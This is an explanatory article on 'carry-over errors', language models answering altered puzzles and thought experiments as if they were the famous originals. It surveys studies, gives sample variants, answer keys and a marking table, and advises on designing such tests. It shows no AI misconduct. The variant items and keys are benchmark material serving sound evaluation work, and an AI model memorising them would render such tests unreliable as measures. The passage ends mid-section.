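# How language models answer altered versions of famous thought experiments and puzzles

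## Famous cases, altered cases and the error of answering the wrong one

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can usually give the standard answer to a famous thought experiment or riddle, but they sometimes give the same answer after someone has changed the detail that made it right. *Misguided Attention*, a public collection of altered puzzles by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), includes an example. A runaway trolley is heading for five dead people. A lever would send it onto another track, where one living person lies tied up. Do you pull it? A model that makes the error treats this as the classic trolley problem. It says something like pulling the lever kills one person and saves five, a utilitarian would pull it, others hold that one may not kill even to save more, and on balance pulling seems right. But the five are already dead, so pulling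 the lever saves nobody and kills the one living person.

In this example, the standard trolley problem is the *original*, meaning the well-known version of a thought experiment, riddle or puzzle, with its usual answer or discussion. The version with the five corpses is an *altered variant*, which reads almost like the original but differs in a detail that changes the right answer or the relevant considerations. This matters because philosophers, psychologists and AI developers use famous cases to find out how a model weighs lives, money or trust, and such a test goes wrong if the model answers the original when given a variant.

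### Three originals

The British philosopher Philippa Foot published the first trolley case in 1967. In the form most people now know, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it to a side track where it will kill one. Most people say that the bystander may pull the lever. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson compared this with a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. One person still dies and five live, but most people say that the bystander may not push him. An old proposal for explaining the difference, if there is one, is that the man on the footbridge is used as the means of saving the five, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect. The trolley case can be told in two sentences, and it puts the belief that fewer deaths are better in conflict with the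 belief that one must not kill. Ethics courses open with it, psychologists have tested it on thousands of people, journalists revived it to discuss self-driving cars, and it became a running joke online.

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it known in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes, a clear one holding $1,000 and a closed one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both. The predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it foresaw that you would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Someone who takes one box can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. One-boxers argue from these sums,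 and taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Two-boxers reply that nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, and that whatever it holds, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. The problem is still discussed in textbooks and on online forums because two rules of rational choice that nearly always agree (choose what has the highest expected value; choose what is better however things stand) lead to opposite choices here, and neither camp has persuaded the other.

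In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two partners in crime in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, serving no time instead of one year, or five years instead of ten. So two prisoners who each reason well serve five years apiece, when they would have served one if both had stayed silent. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, studied the game in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prisoners. The usual discussion adds that the advice can change if the two will meet again many times, because each can then reward or punish the other. Economists use the game to study price wars, political scientists to study arms races, and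 biologists to study how cooperation could evolve, so introductory courses in several subjects cover it.

### How a model learns a famous text

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta who collects chatbot failures, described the first stage of training in an interview, *how to outwit generative ai*. The developers take a text, cut off the end and have the model predict what comes next. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training program then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the one that actually came next a little more probable. It repeats this over a large part of everything ever put on the internet. In a second stage, people rate the model's replies, and the developers adjust it towards the ones that raters liked. Nobody enters the trolley problem or its solution by hand at either stage.

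A sentence that occurs once in the training text moves the model's weights once, and the rest of the text then pulls them in other directions. A passage that occurs thousands of times moves them the same way each time, until the model has memorised it and can predict the rest almost with certainty from the opening words. Memorisation can be word for word, as with a famous speech, or looser. When thousands of pages explain the same puzzle in different words and reach the same conclusion, the model memorises the link between the set-up and the conclusion.

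Repeating the memorised answer does no harm when the question is the original, since that answer is right. But an altered version shares nearly all its words with the original, and everything except the changed detail points towards the familiar discussion. Fraser adds that a user's question, unlike a training text, has no true continuation to match, because it isn't a longer text with the end cut off. The model still produces a likely continuation.

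*Thinking mode* is a setting in which a model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 models made it widely known in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in early 2025. A model bases each word on all the text so far, including its own, so the working influences the answer. The model can restate the question, work out that the five people are dead and drop a first answer that ignored this. cpldcpu credits the o1 models with correcting earlier mistakes this way. Fraser is less sure what the working does. When he read DeepSeek's, he found that the model often reached the right answer quickly, then went back over it repeatedly, sometimes giving wrong answers along the way. He also noticed that such a model treats easy problems as if they were hard, and altered variants are often very easy.

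### The error and its names

A *carry-over error* is an answer that fits the original case but not the altered version given, whatever the cause. The literature has several other names for it, most of which imply a cause. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) uses its title for cases where a model confidently reproduces a memorised solution, or a spurious rationale, that no longer fits the changed puzzle. Other papers use the term "recitation". *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (Williams and Huckle, 2024) calls it overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which compares models and people on questions that only look like riddles, calls it "overgeneralization bias", meaning that the riddle format triggers a strategy the question does not call for. The paper leaves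 open which features of the format trigger it.

*Recall* is a narrower term, meaning that a model gave an answer or argument because it learned that response with a similar text in training. This is one possible cause of a carry-over error. A model might also treat the odd detail as the user's mistake and answer the question it infers the user meant, or it might be unable to solve the altered puzzle and answer the nearest one it can solve. All of these causes can produce the same reply, so a neutral name for the behaviour is useful.

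The name "misguided attention" comes from cpldcpu's collection, whose introduction compares the behaviour to the Einstellung effect, people's habit of applying a practised routine where it no longer fits. In the best-known experiments on the effect, which Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people learned a roundabout way of measuring water with three jars and then kept using it on problems with an obvious short solution. Simplified jug puzzles also make up a good part of cpldcpu's collection.

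### Early examples, 2023 and 2024

One of the first careful demonstrations came from developmental psychology. Early in 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 passed tests of theory of mind (the ability to work out what another person believes) about as well as nine-year-old children. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. When GPT-3.5 had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

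Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the bag to transparent plastic and added that one can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. On a second test sentence, about what Sam is delighted to have found and loves eating, the model favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had first reported an error on that sentence too, but withdrew the claim after tracing it to a stray double space in his prompt, which had led the model to favour "chocolate" at 53%. Because one extra space could change the answer, a single result of this kind deserves some caution.

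Ullman also altered the story in three other ways and made four changes to a second classic test, in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 got all of them wrong. In the most telling change, Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark believed the cat was still in the basket, which would have been the right answer for John. Ullman argued that failures like this should outweigh a high average. He wrote that nobody should credit a machine with 99% success at multiplying if it gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261, because the failure suggests that it never learned the procedure.

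Fraser also saw that once altered stories are public, developers can train on them, and a later model may pass without anyone knowing what it has learned. He thinks this happened to one of his own examples. He began by modifying riddles whose answers were all over the internet, and one of the first was the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it. The contestant does better to switch, which wins two times in three. Fraser made the doors transparent, so that the contestant can see the prize from the start. As he recalls in the interview *how to outwit generative ai*, GPT-3 almost always advised switching, and when he objected that the doors were transparent, it replied that this was a common misconception. By the time of the interview, newer models rarely failed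 on that variant. Fraser was "quite sure" that OpenAI had trained on it, though he offers no evidence beyond the improvement.

Models kept failing another of his examples for longer. In the original riddle, a father and son are in a car accident, the father dies, and the surgeon at the hospital says "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. A post on a personal blog, *claudes dirty secrets* (2025), describes Claude 4 Sonnet failing an altered version in May 2025 by concluding that the boy must have two fathers, an answer that would work for the original. According to the same post, some models replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother even when given an incomplete puzzle.

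Most of Fraser's evidence is screenshots, and readers often replied with screenshots of the same question answered correctly. Both can be genuine, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. A screenshot shows that an error can happen, but not how often. Fraser considers this unpredictability a fault in itself, because users can't tell in advance whether an answer will be correct.

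In April 2024, Williams and Huckle scored seven models on a test of 30 questions. Some were altered puzzles, and the rest covered counting, spatial sense, family relations, language and popular science. In their Monty Hall variant, the contestant picks door 1 and the host asks whether they would like door 2 instead. No door opens, so the contestant learns nothing, and door 2 is no better than door 1. Claude 3 Opus named the Monty Hall problem and replied that it is always to your advantage to switch.

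The two researchers graded all the answers by hand, giving credit for sound reasoning as well as for the right result. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest at 38%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 35%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro came last at 16%, while 14 people who took the quiz averaged 86%. Part of the gap comes from how the questions were chosen, because the test included only questions that the researchers judged easy for an average adult and that at least one model got wrong. The test also has so few questions that the margins of error are wide (23% to 55% for GPT-4 Turbo), and the averages combine altered puzzles with questions that have no famous original. Scores rose when the models could ask clarifying questions before answering, to 52% for GPT-4 Turbo, but the replies can reveal the changed detail.

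In May 2024, the same month that Williams and Huckle released their paper, cpldcpu started Misguided Attention, a free collection of prompts on GitHub. By January 2025 it held more than fifty, many of them from other GitHub users and from Reddit. In one prompt, Schrödinger's cat is already dead when it goes into the box, and the model is asked how likely it is to be alive afterwards. In another, a barber shaves all the men who visit him, which removes the paradox about whether he shaves himself. In a third, a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage only has to get the goat across the river, but every model that cpldcpu tried gave the full solution for all three. A simpler version has a man and a sheep with a boat that holds them both. Some models still sent them back and forth, and some took precautions against the man eating the sheep. Claude Sonnet suggested two of the prompts, including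 one in which the cabbage is an undercover detective.

The remarks beside the prompts are one person's impressions, without counts of how many times each model was asked each question, and a few prompts have no settled answer. cpldcpu concedes that a variant on the surprise hanging leaves room for interpretation. In the November 2024 version, cpldcpu noted beside the dead-trolley prompt that the only models found to solve it were GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. By the January 2025 version, cpldcpu had removed that note, reported steady improvement across the collection and begun to score models on part of it.

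## Writing an altered puzzle and marking the answers

To measure how often a model makes a carry-over error, the tester chooses an original that the model knows, makes the smallest edit that changes the answer, checks that nobody could reasonably dispute the new answer, puts both versions to the model many times, and marks the replies. The fullest instructions for writing variants are those that Malek, Ge and colleagues gave their puzzle writers for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, simplified 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers and called the results "unpuzzles".

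### Choosing the original

A model can only recall an answer that it has learned, so Malek and colleagues told their writers to use puzzles that every language model solves readily. They also told the writers to prefer puzzles whose answer is yes, no or a whole number, because these answers are easy to check.

Still, a right answer to the original is weak evidence that the model has met it before, since a capable model may solve it. *The Riddle Riddle* tested whether models had memorized the text itself, by giving nine models the first 40% of the words of each of 30 riddles and asking them to continue the original word for word. In a trial run, the first 20% often wasn't enough to identify the riddle, and the first 60% left little except a stock closing question, which a model can guess. Each continuation was scored from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared with the real text,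 and 0.8 or more counted as near-verbatim. All nine models reproduced the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo), but none reproduced some of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one, though it paraphrased many closely, so a low score doesn't prove that a model has never learned the riddle or its answer.

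Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took original puzzles from Wikipedia, puzzle forums and brainteaser collections, and added some that ChatGPT wrote to imitate human ones. Models have no stock answer to a riddle that nobody had published, so if a model fails on a variant of one of these, the cause is probably something other than recall.

A model's score on the original puzzles is also the baseline for its score on the altered ones. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) selected classic puzzles that the best models handle well, but scores on the originals still ranged from 86% for DeepSeek-R1 to 35% for a small Qwen model. If a model fails the original, its failure on the altered version isn't evidence that the edit caused the error. A careful tester removes such puzzles for that model, or at least reports the two scores side by side.

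### Making the edit

Malek and colleagues ask for a minimal edit that makes the puzzle trivial to solve and the old solution unnecessary or wrong. If possible, the edit should also change the answer to the simple question used to check the original. One of their examples begins with 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if closed, closing it if open), and so on up to the hundredth person. A locker ends up open if an odd number of people change it, which happens only when its number is a square, so ten lockers end up open. In the variant, the story stops after the second person, so 50 lockers are open. Gemini answered 10 for both versions.

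Their last instruction is to check that large models still give the old answer or use the old solution, and to start again if they don't. This finds weak spots efficiently, but the finished collection contains only variants that some model has already failed, so it can't show how often a model would fail on altered puzzles in general. Williams and Huckle's test has the same limitation. Estimating that rate requires keeping every sound variant, including the ones that models pass.

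Yan and colleagues set different rules for the 17 people who collected and altered their puzzles, which are in Chinese. Each altered problem had to require a completely different idea to solve, so changing 30 km/h to 60 km/h wasn't enough. It also had to have one reasonable answer and change as few words as possible. At least one of six moderators then checked each pair. In one pair, two cars set out at the same time from cities 300 km apart, at 60 and 70 km/h. In the original, they drive towards each other and meet after 300/130, or about 2.3 hours, while in the variant they drive away from each other and never meet.

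The best rules depend on what the tester wants to find out. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie, and a program edits one character's statement. The new puzzle should look like the old one, be solvable by the same method at about the same difficulty, and have exactly one solution, which differs from the old one. A model will pass this kind of variant if it has learned the method and fail if it has only memorised the answer. In the locker variant, by contrast, the learned method leads the model to the wrong answer.

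Language models can draft variants, but most drafts are unusable. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to propose five altered versions of each of 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and of 130 hard problems from a second mathematics test. OpenAI's o4-mini and then a person with mathematical training checked whether the new condition was free of contradictions, whether the problem still had a solution, and whether that solution differed from the original one. Of the 450 competition variants, 34 passed, as did 50 of the other 650, under 8% in both cases. One rejected draft multiplied a number of cards by −3. GPT-4o mini was a small model, and a current one would probably do better, but somebody would still have to check its work.

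### Four kinds of edit

The first kind of alteration removes the difficulty. In one puzzle that Malek and colleagues altered, four people with supplies must cross a river in a boat that carries at most 100 kg. The variant raises the limit to 300 kg. The people and supplies weigh 290 kg in total, so one crossing is enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights and wrote that 290 kg was within the limit, but then wrote that they could not all go at once because the boat could carry only 300 kg. It answered that five crossings were needed.

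The usual problem with such an edit is that it allows a second answer. If a drawer holds only green socks, any two make a pair, but the writers had to add that left and right socks are alike. Some of the puzzles that Jang and colleagues simplified ended up with several plausible answers, so they added an instruction to find the simplest valid solution. This settles the answer but gives the model a hint that the original doesn't contain, so a fair comparison includes the instruction in both versions.

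Changing only a number often alters a puzzle too little. The old answer may still be right, in which case the variant can't reveal a carry-over error. Or the old method may still work, which is why Yan and colleagues banned such edits.

Riddles allow a third kind of edit, deleting the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the variant from *The Riddle Riddle*, he rides out on Monday, so nothing needs explaining, but the closing question is still "How is this possible?" Another variant describes a boat filled with people, with more than a single person on board, followed by a similar question. A reader could reasonably suspect a catch, so the wording accounts for some of the error, although most people who took the same test weren't misled.

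The fourth kind of alteration makes the question unanswerable. Of the 158 text puzzles in the collection by Yan and colleagues, 32 have variants with no solution, such as finding the ball of a different weight with an inaccurate balance. Some leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognised fewer than 10% of these as unsolvable. However, a deliberate impossibility can look like a typing error. If a question gives the price of pears and asks for the price of apples, a helpful assistant might well assume that the user meant pears, so the team included few such questions. They also tried opening every problem with a statement that it contained no mistakes and a request to take it literally, but the average gap between originals and variants shrank only from 52 points to 47. For an unanswerable question, that statement could mislead the model, because it suggests that a solution exists. Telling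 the model, with both versions, that "no solution" is an acceptable reply avoids this.

### The chameleon puzzle in full

In one puzzle used by Malek and colleagues, changing a single digit can change the answer. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

Dividing the counts 13, 15 and 17 by 3 leaves remainders of 1, 0 and 2, which are all different. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Adding 2 to a number has the same effect on its remainder as subtracting 1, so every meeting shifts all three remainders by the same amount, and they stay different. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0 and would have the same remainder. That can never happen, so the answer is no.

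In the variant there are 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. If each purple one meets a different yellow one, those 30 turn maroon, and all 47 are then maroon. The answer is yes, and finding it only requires noticing that two groups are equal.

Other changes to the first number would have worked less well:

| Purple, yellow, maroon | Remainders | Can all match? |
|---|---|---|
| 13, 15, 17 (original) | 1, 0, 2 | No |
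| 16, 15, 17 | 1, 0, 2 | No |
| 14, 15, 17 | 2, 0, 2 | Yes, all yellow, but only after a yellow and a maroon have met to even up the other two groups |
| 15, 15, 17 (variant) | 0, 0, 2 | Yes, all maroon, by pairing off the equal groups |

With 16 purple chameleons, a model that recited the original answer would be right. With 14, a model could fail because the puzzle is still fairly hard. Only changing the number to 15 makes the answer both obvious and different from the original.

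Gemini 1.5 Pro answered no to the variant. It worked through the remainders, as one would for the original, and nearly found the right answer. But it calculated the remainder of 47 in the all-maroon ending as 1 instead of 2, and so ruled out the only possible ending.

### Checking that the new answer is beyond dispute

An *answer key* is the answer, or list of acceptable answers, that the tester fixes before running the test. *The Riddle Riddle* registered a key with one answer per question in advance, but some questions had other valid answers. In the riddle about a cowboy who arrives and leaves on Sunday, the usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday, but he could also have ridden in just after midnight on Sunday, stayed the night and left that morning. The researchers therefore added a second, permissive key that accepted any answer that resolved the question logically, and reported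 results under both. The choice of key changed some scores considerably. For example, people got 36.7% of the genuine riddles right under the strict key and 50.5% under the permissive one. The main result, that models do worse on the variants than on the originals, held under both.

Several answer keys in the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues are disputable. In one riddle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog reaches him dry without using the bridge because the river is frozen. The variant adds a hot day and heavy rain that soaks the man, and its key is that the dog is bald and so has no fur to get wet. The rain counts against a frozen river, but it doesn't establish that the dog is bald, since a waterproof coat would also explain why it stayed dry. The marking instructions allowed credit only for answers that meant the same as the key, however plausible the alternative.

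The team dealt with some of this by rewriting 43 of the more open questions. In the new version of the dog riddle, the model has to choose which is more likely, that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. This removes most of the doubt, but it also gives the model the right answer as one of two options. The writers tried each rewording on the models they were testing and revised it until the replies showed no ambiguity. This favours questions that the models can answer, the opposite of how Malek's writers selected theirs.

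Another variant puts three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and two of the eight combinations avoid a collision, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the answer key gives 0. One model wrote that it interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4, which is a sensible reading of a garbled sentence. "All the ants walk clockwise" would have tested the same thing without the ambiguity.

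In the last example, a condemned man must choose between three rooms. In the original, the third room holds lions that haven't eaten for three years, so they must be dead. In the variant, they haven't eaten for three days. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the lions, on the grounds that three days without food would leave them dead or harmless. That is false, and plainly a carry-over error. But the key's answer is the first room, "full of fireplace of raging fires", because a fire in a fireplace is safe, and most readers would find that debatable. A marker can handle such cases by recording separately whether the reply matches the key and whether it matches the original's answer. This also identifies replies that miss the key for reasons unrelated to the original.

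### Running both versions many times

Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, one run per question isn't enough. In *The Riddle Riddle*, each model answered all 60 questions ten times, in separate conversations with the same instruction, giving 5,400 replies in total. Yan and colleagues ran each question five times. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0. The model then nearly always picks the most probable next word, which makes results easier to repeat but hides how often users would see a different answer.

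Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's error rate. A model that gets a variant right ten times out of ten could still have an error rate of up to about 26%, because a model with that rate would get ten in a row right about one time in twenty. More runs also can't replace more puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 300 answers to the altered riddles, but there were only 30 riddles, and the margin around its estimated accuracy of 30% runs from 20% to 43%. The original puzzle needs as many runs as the variant, under the same settings and instructions.

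### Scores on 149 variants

The October 2025 study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues uses 25 original puzzles and 149 variants, about six for each puzzle. The researchers changed constraints, numbers or other details by hand. The paper reports scores for eleven models, although its limitations section says eight. Six are closed models, available only through a company's service, and five are open models, which anyone can download.

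| Model | Type | Variants right, of 149 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | closed | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 81 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | open | 74 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 69 | 46.3% |
| Phi 4 | open | 48 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | open | 46 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 44 | 29.5% |
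| InternLM | open | 40 | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | open | 33 | 22.1% |

People marked the closed models' answers, and an automatic judge marked the open models' answers. The paper says accuracy on the originals was near-perfect but gives no figure for any model, so readers can't work out how much the edit contributed to each failure. Near-perfect accuracy is believable for o3 but less so for the small open models. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 35% on the Chinese originals used by Yan and colleagues.

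Comparisons between models also need care. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed but missed 25 that the older model solved, a net gain of 12. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how many of these 62 differences are due to chance.

### Marking the final answer

People mark short answers reliably but slowly, so most studies give the question, the answer key and the reply to a second language model to judge. The judge in the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues agreed with human markers on about 96% of final answers. That is good agreement, but the other 4% amounts to about six answers out of 149, more than the difference between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human markers were told to mark doubtful answers false, which lowers every score a little.

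In *The Riddle Riddle*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the replies, and a person independently marked 240 of them. The paper reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was between 0.90 and 0.93 on whether the answer was right, and between 0.81 and 0.83 on whether the model had used a trick or taken the question literally.

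Judges can also make the carry-over error themselves. Malek and colleagues found that models often called a solution wrong when its reasoning didn't follow that of the original puzzle. They therefore asked the judge whether the model's reasoning differed from the key's and whether the key supported its conclusion, and counted a reply as right only if it passed both checks. The results were still poor. The judges seem to have erred mainly by rejecting right answers, although the paper's labels suggest the opposite. It calls the larger of two error rates the false-positive rate, with "positive" meaning a correct solution, which would mean the judges accepted wrong answers. But it also concludes that automatic marking gives a conservative estimate of performance, which follows only if the judges reject right answers. The four judges' false-positive rates on Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies support that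 conclusion. They were 35.3%, 11.8%, 64.7% and 23.5%, which are 6, 2, 11 and 4 out of 17, the number of variants that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right.

On this reading, GPT-4o rejected 65% to 80% of right answers, depending on which model had written them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge overall, rejected 12% to 40%. No judge accepted more than about 8% of wrong answers. A judge that rejects right answers makes models look more prone to the error than they are. The judge in *The Riddle Riddle* was much newer and only had to match a reply against a list of answers, which may explain why it did much better. A tester who uses an automatic judge should have people check a sample of its marking, and the sample should include replies from every model because the judge's error rates vary by model.

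### Marking the working

OpenAI's o1 answered yes to the chameleon variant, and a judge with only the answer key would mark it correct, but its reasoning was wrong. It added the number of purple chameleons to twice the number of yellow ones, and correctly noted that the sum's remainder on division by 3 never changes. The sum starts at 15 + 30 = 45, which has remainder 0. The remainder would be 2 if all 47 chameleons were purple, 1 if all were yellow, and 0 if all were maroon. Only the all-maroon ending fits, so o1 concluded that it was possible. This rules out the other two endings but doesn't show that the third can be reached. For example, three yellow chameleons have the same remainder as three maroon ones, but they can never change colour, because that requires two chameleons of different colours to meet. o1 never gave the simple proof, in which the purple and yellow chameleons pair off.

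Malek and colleagues use the term "context corruption" for wrong or superfluous material that comes from the original puzzle. Four people looked for it in every solution whose working they could read. They found it in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of those, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the variant wrong. In ten it went wrong in some other way, and in six it still reached the right answer. They found such material 76 times in GPT-4o's solutions, 13 times with a right answer. GPT-4o solved 19 variants in total, so about two-thirds of its right answers included material from the original. Some of this material is harmless, such as an unnecessary remark about the classic version, and a marker should distinguish it from faulty reasoning.

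Jang and colleagues use the working differently, to check whether the model registered the changed condition at all. A judge checks whether the first 15 paragraphs reflect the condition, since longer extracts made the judge less reliable. The score is the share of right answers among only the runs that registered it. If a model registers the change in 80 runs out of 100 and answers 40 of those correctly, it scores 50%. This separates a model that overlooked the edit from one that noticed it and still went wrong. On the altered competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B registered the condition in 76% of runs and answered 59% of those correctly. QwQ-32B, which always writes out long working, registered it more often (82%) but then answered only 49% correctly. Each score has a margin of about seven points, so the difference in correct answers is uncertain.

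Their other measure compares each paragraph of the working with written solutions to the original and to the variant, and reports the share of paragraphs closer to the original's solution. Accuracy held steady until that share reached about 40%, then fell steeply. A paragraph can resemble the original's solution either because the model is following it or because the model mentions it in order to reject it, so the measure is better for finding suspicious replies than for classifying them.

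Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use the most detailed scheme, treating each sentence of the working as a step with a premise and a conclusion. If both are right, the step is sound. A right premise with a wrong conclusion is a "deductive failure", a wrong premise with a wrong conclusion is a "compounded failure", and a wrong premise with a right conclusion is "fortuitous correctness". Sentences that only restate a clue form a fifth class. The scheme divides wrong premises into five types: distorting a clue, relying on too little evidence, assuming something unstated, repeating an earlier mistake, and deriving an assumption wrongly. It divides wrong conclusions into three types: following from a bad premise, failing to eliminate a candidate, and other fallacies.

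GPT-4o applied the scheme to 50 solutions, ten from each of the five open models. It labeled about half of the steps as sound and a quarter to a third as deductive or compounded failures. The most common fault in a premise was too little evidence (24–27% of such faults), followed by unstated assumptions (21–23%). But GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 71% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 89–93% of the time, so a lead of a few points may come from how GPT-4o labels steps. The annotators also had instructions to mark an error when they were unsure. The scheme has no class for steps copied from the original puzzle, so the counts can't support the paper's claim that phantom recall is one of the two main sources of error.

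## Altering the trolley problem and other moral cases

In the chameleon puzzle, anyone can check that 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all end up the same colour, and a person who still denies it has made a mistake. In the original trolley problem, most people would pull the lever and some philosophers think that is wrong, but no calculation can settle the disagreement. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, point out that moral reasoning, unlike mathematics, has no objective answer to score against. They therefore sort models' arguments by type instead of marking them right or wrong.

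Asking experts doesn't settle which answers are right, because experts often disagree. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (2024), three language models wrote 1,248 hard questions in medical ethics, and twelve physicians each answered about 125 of them. Physicians agreed with one another 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time. An answer key based on one physician's answers would therefore mark, on average, more than four in ten of another's wrong. The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, but that doesn't make them better judges, since they may have learned from similar texts.

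The answer key for an altered moral case therefore has to suit the edit. Some edits remove the moral conflict, so the key can be a verdict, as with a puzzle. Others turn one famous case into another, which has its own standard discussion that a model can recall. Still others add a detail whose importance people dispute, so the key has to describe what a good answer should cover.

### Edits that remove the conflict

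Misguided Attention has one trolley prompt, "No Trolley Problem", in which the five people are already dead. cpldcpu gives no answer key, only the general expectation that a model should solve each problem as it stands, but the right answer is easy to work out. Pulling the lever causes one death and doing nothing causes none, so neither a utilitarian nor someone who thinks killing is always wrong would pull it. Someone who thinks letting people die is as bad as killing them wouldn't pull it either, because there is nobody left to let die.

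The wording could still cause a dispute, because "five dead people" might be read as five people who are as good as dead, or as a typing error. "Five people who died yesterday" would rule out both readings. If a model replies that the user probably meant living people and then answers both versions, it has read the text correctly, and a marker should count that reply separately from ordinary errors.

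The verdict alone isn't enough to mark the reply, because a model can refuse to pull for the wrong reason. Any words that give the five something to lose come from the original. These made-up phrases cover the usual cases:

| Words in the reply | How to mark them |
|---|---|
| "Pulling the lever saves five people" | Carry-over error: nobody on the main track can be saved |
| "If I do nothing, five people will die" | Carry-over error: they have died already |
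| "A utilitarian would pull the lever" | Carry-over error: in this version a utilitarian wouldn't |
| "I wouldn't pull it, because it is wrong to kill one person to save five" | Right verdict, but a carry-over error in the reason |
| "The five are already dead, but pulling still minimises the loss of life" | The model registered the edit and then reasoned as if it hadn't |
| "This resembles the trolley problem, but the five are already dead, so I'd leave the lever alone" | Correct: mentioning the original is harmless |

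Another way to remove the conflict is to leave the five alive and empty the side track. Everyone should then pull the lever, since it saves five people and harms nobody. But this variant reveals fewer errors, because models usually favour pulling in the original too. In Himmelreich's *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), four OpenAI models told the user to pull the lever in 94% to 100% of runs of the standard case. A model that overlooked the empty track would therefore give the right verdict, and only a remark about sacrificing the one person would reveal the mistake. In the dead-trolley variant, the popular verdict is wrong, so most errors show in the verdict. Using both variants also exposes a model that always pulls the lever or never does.

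A tester can also ask about the facts of an altered trolley problem instead of what someone should do. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* (2024) proposes a prompting method in which the model lists a question's explicit facts before answering. In one of its test questions, a trolley is heading away from five people, and the model must say whether pulling the lever affects people's lives. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed "away from five people" as a separate fact and received full marks. Its answer also included the point that the question doesn't specify what happens if someone pulls the lever. This is a fair objection, because the facts it listed don't include whether anyone is on the other track. A tester could fix this by adding that the other track is empty.

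### Altered cases in medical ethics

In July 2025 the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published "Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning", by Shelly Soffer, Vera Sorin, Girish Nadkarni and Eyal Klang. According to an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the two senior authors work, the team knew that models stumble over slightly altered puzzles and wanted to see whether they also stumble over ethical dilemmas in medicine. They gave several commercially available models a mix of lateral-thinking puzzles and well-known medical-ethics cases with small changes.

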